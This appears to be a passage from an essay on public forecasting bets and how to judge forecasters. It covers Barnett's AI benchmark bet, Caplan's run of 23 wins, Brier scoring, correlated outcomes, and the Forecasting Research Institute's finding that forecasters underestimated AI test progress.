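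These proposals would remove Silver's interest in who won, but they would do less for accuracy than Tabarrok thought. Suppose the pot is $1, Silver gives Obama probability *p*, and the true chance is *q*. Backing Obama then earns *q* − *p* on average, and backing his opponent earns *p* − *q*, so choosing a side at random earns zero on average, however bad the forecast is. Silver would have a financial reason to be accurate only if he disliked risk. The square of his gain or loss is, on average, the Brier score of his forecast, so stating his honest probability would minimize his swings. The newspaper could punish bad forecasts directly by letting a well-informed critic choose Silver's side.

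### What the 2022 offer showed about sincerity

Barnett later thought the terms of the 2022 offer had been poor for his own side, yet few people accepted it. A reader wondered if this was a case of "actual beliefs vs talked about beliefs". Barnett replied that most people hadn't realised how weak some of the benchmarks were.

The $1,000 limit is a simpler explanation. Two people used it up, and at least one other person who wanted to bet asked if they were too late. We can't tell from two acceptances how many more people would have bet without the limit. Refusing a bet counts against a person's sincerity only if they could have taken it and understood how good the terms were.

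Another critic complained that the 2030 terms would lock up money for eight years for a 33% return, probably less than an index fund would earn. Risking $1,500 to win $500 returns about 3.8% a year if the win comes at the deadline. But the published terms didn't require a deposit, so the taker could have kept the $1,500 in an index fund and also collected the $500 for winning.

The offer tested Barnett better than it tested the people he was challenging, because he had to put numbers on his beliefs and then explain why they had changed, while those who declined didn't have to explain anything.

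### How little twenty bets show

Suppose someone makes 20 independent bets and gives each a 70% chance of winning. If they are well calibrated, they will win 14 on average. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the share they win and the true rate, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) ≈ 0.10,

or about 10 percentage points. So a well-calibrated bettor will win ten or fewer about 5% of the time. Someone who says 70% but really has a 50% chance in each bet will win 14 or more about 6% of the time. It takes 84 bets to reduce the standard error to 5 points.

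Separate bets on AI are usually correlated, like the milestones within a single bet. Let ρ be the correlation between any two outcomes. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always go the same way. If every pair of bets has the same correlation, the variance of the share won is 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent bets. So *n* bets carry as much information about the hit rate as

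*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.3, twenty bets are worth 20/6.7, or about three, and the standard error rises to about 27 points. Making more bets of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.3 here.

A correlation of 0.3 is moderate. If two bets each have a 70% chance of winning, winning the first raises the chance of winning the second to 79%, and losing the first lowers it to 49%. In the earlier example, each milestone had a 55% chance if AI progress was fast and a 5% chance if it was slow, and that difference alone produces a correlation of almost exactly 0.3.

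Corbyn's weather bets show how much the assumption of independence matters. He made about 25 a month and won 80% of them over six months. Hanson put the chance of doing this by luck between 1 in 200 and 1 in 10^20, depending on how independent the bets were.

### Caplan's 23 wins

In April 2023 Caplan told The Guardian that 23 of his bets had come due and he had won them all. Earlier, when the count stood at 20, he had compared one bet to a tennis match, which the weaker player may win, and a betting record to a ranking (Caplan 2020). Someone who wins ten bets out of ten, he wrote, "almost certainly has superior knowledge and judgment".

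Luck is an unlikely explanation for winning all 23 bets unless the bets were strongly correlated. The table gives the probability of winning them all with a 50% chance of winning each one. It uses the beta-binomial model, a standard way to let a common cause raise or lower each bet's chance together.

| Correlation between bets | Chance of winning all 23 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 8.4 million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,100 |
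| 0.3 | 1 in 32 |

Caplan had bet on subjects as different as elections, the euro and the American bank bailout, so the outcomes were probably only weakly correlated overall. But some of his wins had a common cause. After the 2016 election, he announced that he had won three bets: Hillary Clinton had lost, the third-party candidate Gary Johnson had got less than 5% of the vote, and Donald Trump would not concede by Saturday. Trump's victory decided the first bet and made the third an almost certain win.

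Even leaving luck aside, the record can't show whether Caplan is well calibrated, because he didn't publish his probabilities. If he gave himself a 75% chance in each bet, and the bets were independent, a perfect run had a chance of about 1 in 750, which would suggest he was much too cautious. If he gave himself 98%, the run had a 63% chance and his confidence was about right.

How Caplan chose his bets explains the run better than luck does. Gelman credited his good judgment about which offers to accept, since people came to him with strong, unrealistic opinions and he turned those into bets. In one of the earliest bets in his inventory (Caplan 2016), he staked $200 against $1 that Ron Paul would not be the next president. Those odds imply a probability of 99.5%, so winning proves almost nothing. Most of the others were at even odds, but several of Gelman's readers thought Caplan's opponents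 had accepted terrible terms. One noted that Caplan had never said how many bets he had turned down.

Caplan says he looks for people who make exaggerated claims with too much confidence, and that he is "almost always betting against drama". If that approach wins 95% of the time, someone who knows nothing else about the subjects has about a 31% chance of winning 23 bets in a row. Spotting exaggeration and finding someone willing to bet on it takes skill, but that skill is narrower than forecasting.

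A perfect record also suggests that Caplan has passed up good bets, as one of his readers pointed out. At even odds, a bet with a 60% chance of winning is profitable on average, but anyone who regularly takes such bets will lose many of them. The tally also leaves out bets not yet due. In 2020 another reader checked the open bets and found one that Caplan was not on track to win, a bet on global temperature that Caplan already expected to lose.

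Caplan's exam bet with Barnett followed the same method, but Barnett studied AI trends for a living, unlike an opponent with a wild opinion about an election. Betting against dramatic claims fails in the cases people most want to know about, the few technologies that live up to them. Caplan's twenty-three wins on other subjects are very weak evidence about whether AI is one of those technologies. If it is, he could lose both the exam bet and his bet with Karnofsky, and onlookers should treat those losses as largely one mistake.

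The winner of the best-known bet of this kind also chose which bets to take. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would become cheaper over ten years, after inflation, and won easily. Katherine Kiel and colleagues later tried the same bet on other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. According to *Truth Serum*, an essay on Caplan's blog, Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a long list of new bets in 1995, and he refused them all. Simon said the new bets were not really about human well-being, and compared them to betting on the state of the track when he had predicted better performances at the next Olympics. That is a fair complaint about proxies, but Simon's resolved bets don't show how he would have done on the ones he refused.

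### Bets compared with scored forecasts

Suppose two people take the same side of the same ten even-odds bets, and six of the bets win. Their betting records are identical. But one of them gave each bet a 55% chance and the other gave each 95%. The first person's Brier score is

0.6 × 0.45² + 0.4 × 0.55² = 0.2425,

and the second person's is

0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.3625.

Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The second person did worse than that but made the same amount of money as the first. When a forecaster gives the same probability *p* to a group of events and a share *h* of them happen, the Brier score is *h*(1 − *h*) + (*p* − *h*)². The second term, which is the penalty for poor calibration, is 0.0025 for the first person and 0.1225 for the second.

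For comparison, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the language model GPT-4.5 on a public leaderboard in October 2025. Superforecasters are people who excelled in earlier forecasting tournaments. A person who always gave the correct answer a probability of 71.5% would score about 0.081.

Scores can also mislead, because a forecaster can get a good score by picking easy questions. Anyone who gave Ron Paul a 0.5% chance of becoming president got a nearly perfect score of 0.000025. Two people's scores are comparable only if they answered the same questions, as they do in a tournament. An advantage of bets is that the opponent has a financial reason to check the wording.

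### How forecasters did on AI

Between June and October 2022, soon after Barnett and Besiroglu made their offer, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute reported the results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of the resolved questions concerned AI test results, and both the superforecasters and the experts had thought the actual outcomes unlikely.

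| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the IMO by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Three of these tests also appear in the 2022 bet, so many skilled forecasters made much the same mistake as Barnett. The experts gave the olympiad question a probability of 8.6%, close to Paul Christiano's estimate. Their Brier score on this question was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible score.

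Four misses in the same direction are weaker evidence of poor calibration than they seem, because fast progress could have caused all of them. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.3, four questions provide about as much information as two independent ones. If the four were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would give all four outcomes about a 1 in 32,000 chance of happening, and the experts' forecasts about 1 in 500. However strongly the outcomes are correlated, the chance of all four can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. Bad luck is a plausible explanation for the experts' misses, but a weaker one for the superforecasters'.

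Both groups were too optimistic about some technologies. They forecast that green hydrogen would cost $4.50 or $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air that year, the superforecasters by a factor of 32 and the experts by a factor of 60. Someone who always bet against rapid progress would have done well on those questions and badly on AI.

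Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat the simple methods of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. That is also a reason not to be too impressed by a long run of successful bets on the status quo. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

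The institute also checked whether people who were more accurate on the short-run questions had different views about long-run risks, including extinction. It found correlations close to zero. Winning several bets on AI benchmarks, whether for or against rapid progress, is therefore not much reason to trust someone more on whether AI will be catastrophic.

The institute now also surveys a standing panel. Its early rounds included 68 economists, 119 people who work on AI policy, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, along with computer scientists and people from industry. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel seems to be adjusting, as experts and superforecasters in a survey from 20 April to 11 May expected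 AI to have a larger impact than they did about nine months earlier (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

Experts and superforecasters still give late dates for AGI. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute's definition is demanding: AI has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecasters underestimated test scores, which is a reason to suspect that their AGI dates are too late, but it doesn't show by how much. Nobody will be able to score those dates for a long time, which is why the questions that resolve sooner matter.

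### Keeping a useful record

A bettor can fix most of these problems with a spreadsheet. Each entry should list the bet's terms, its odds, and the bettor's probability on the day of signing. It also helps to log refused bets, with a probability and the reason for refusing, and to score them when the answer is known. Caplan's readers could then see whether he is as accurate about claims he declines to bet on as about those he bets on.

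Whenever the probability changes, the bettor should record the new figure and the date, and leave the old one in place. Suppose a bettor puts the probability of an event at 70% during the first year of a three-year bet and at 30% during the last two, and the event doesn't happen. The first forecast alone scores 0.49 and the last alone scores 0.09. Weighting each score by how long the bettor held the forecast gives 0.22, which is fairer than either but can't be calculated without the dates.

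The bettor should also score every entry and spread the questions over unrelated subjects. If questions on the same subject have a correlation of 0.3, 20 questions about AI give about as much information as three independent ones, while four questions on each of five unrelated subjects give about as much as ten and a half. But the 2022 tournament suggests that someone can be too hopeful about hydrogen and too doubtful about AI, so the AI questions also need their own score, which will be rough for years.

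Finally, the record should include the reason for each probability. Critics complained in 2022 that Barnett and Besiroglu had offered a bet without an argument. Barnett replied that if every bet had to come with one, people would spend hours writing and make fewer bets. That is true of a full argument, but one sentence for each condition would have been enough. For the MATH condition, he would have had to write that he was relying on other people's descriptions of the problems, and that might have led him to read some of the problems himself.

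His public comments on the bet make a fairly good log when put in order. His reasons get better over time, and readers can check them against the benchmarks or later models. But he gave no probabilities after the summer of 2022. If he had written 10% or 2% when he conceded, readers could have scored the forecast behind his concession.
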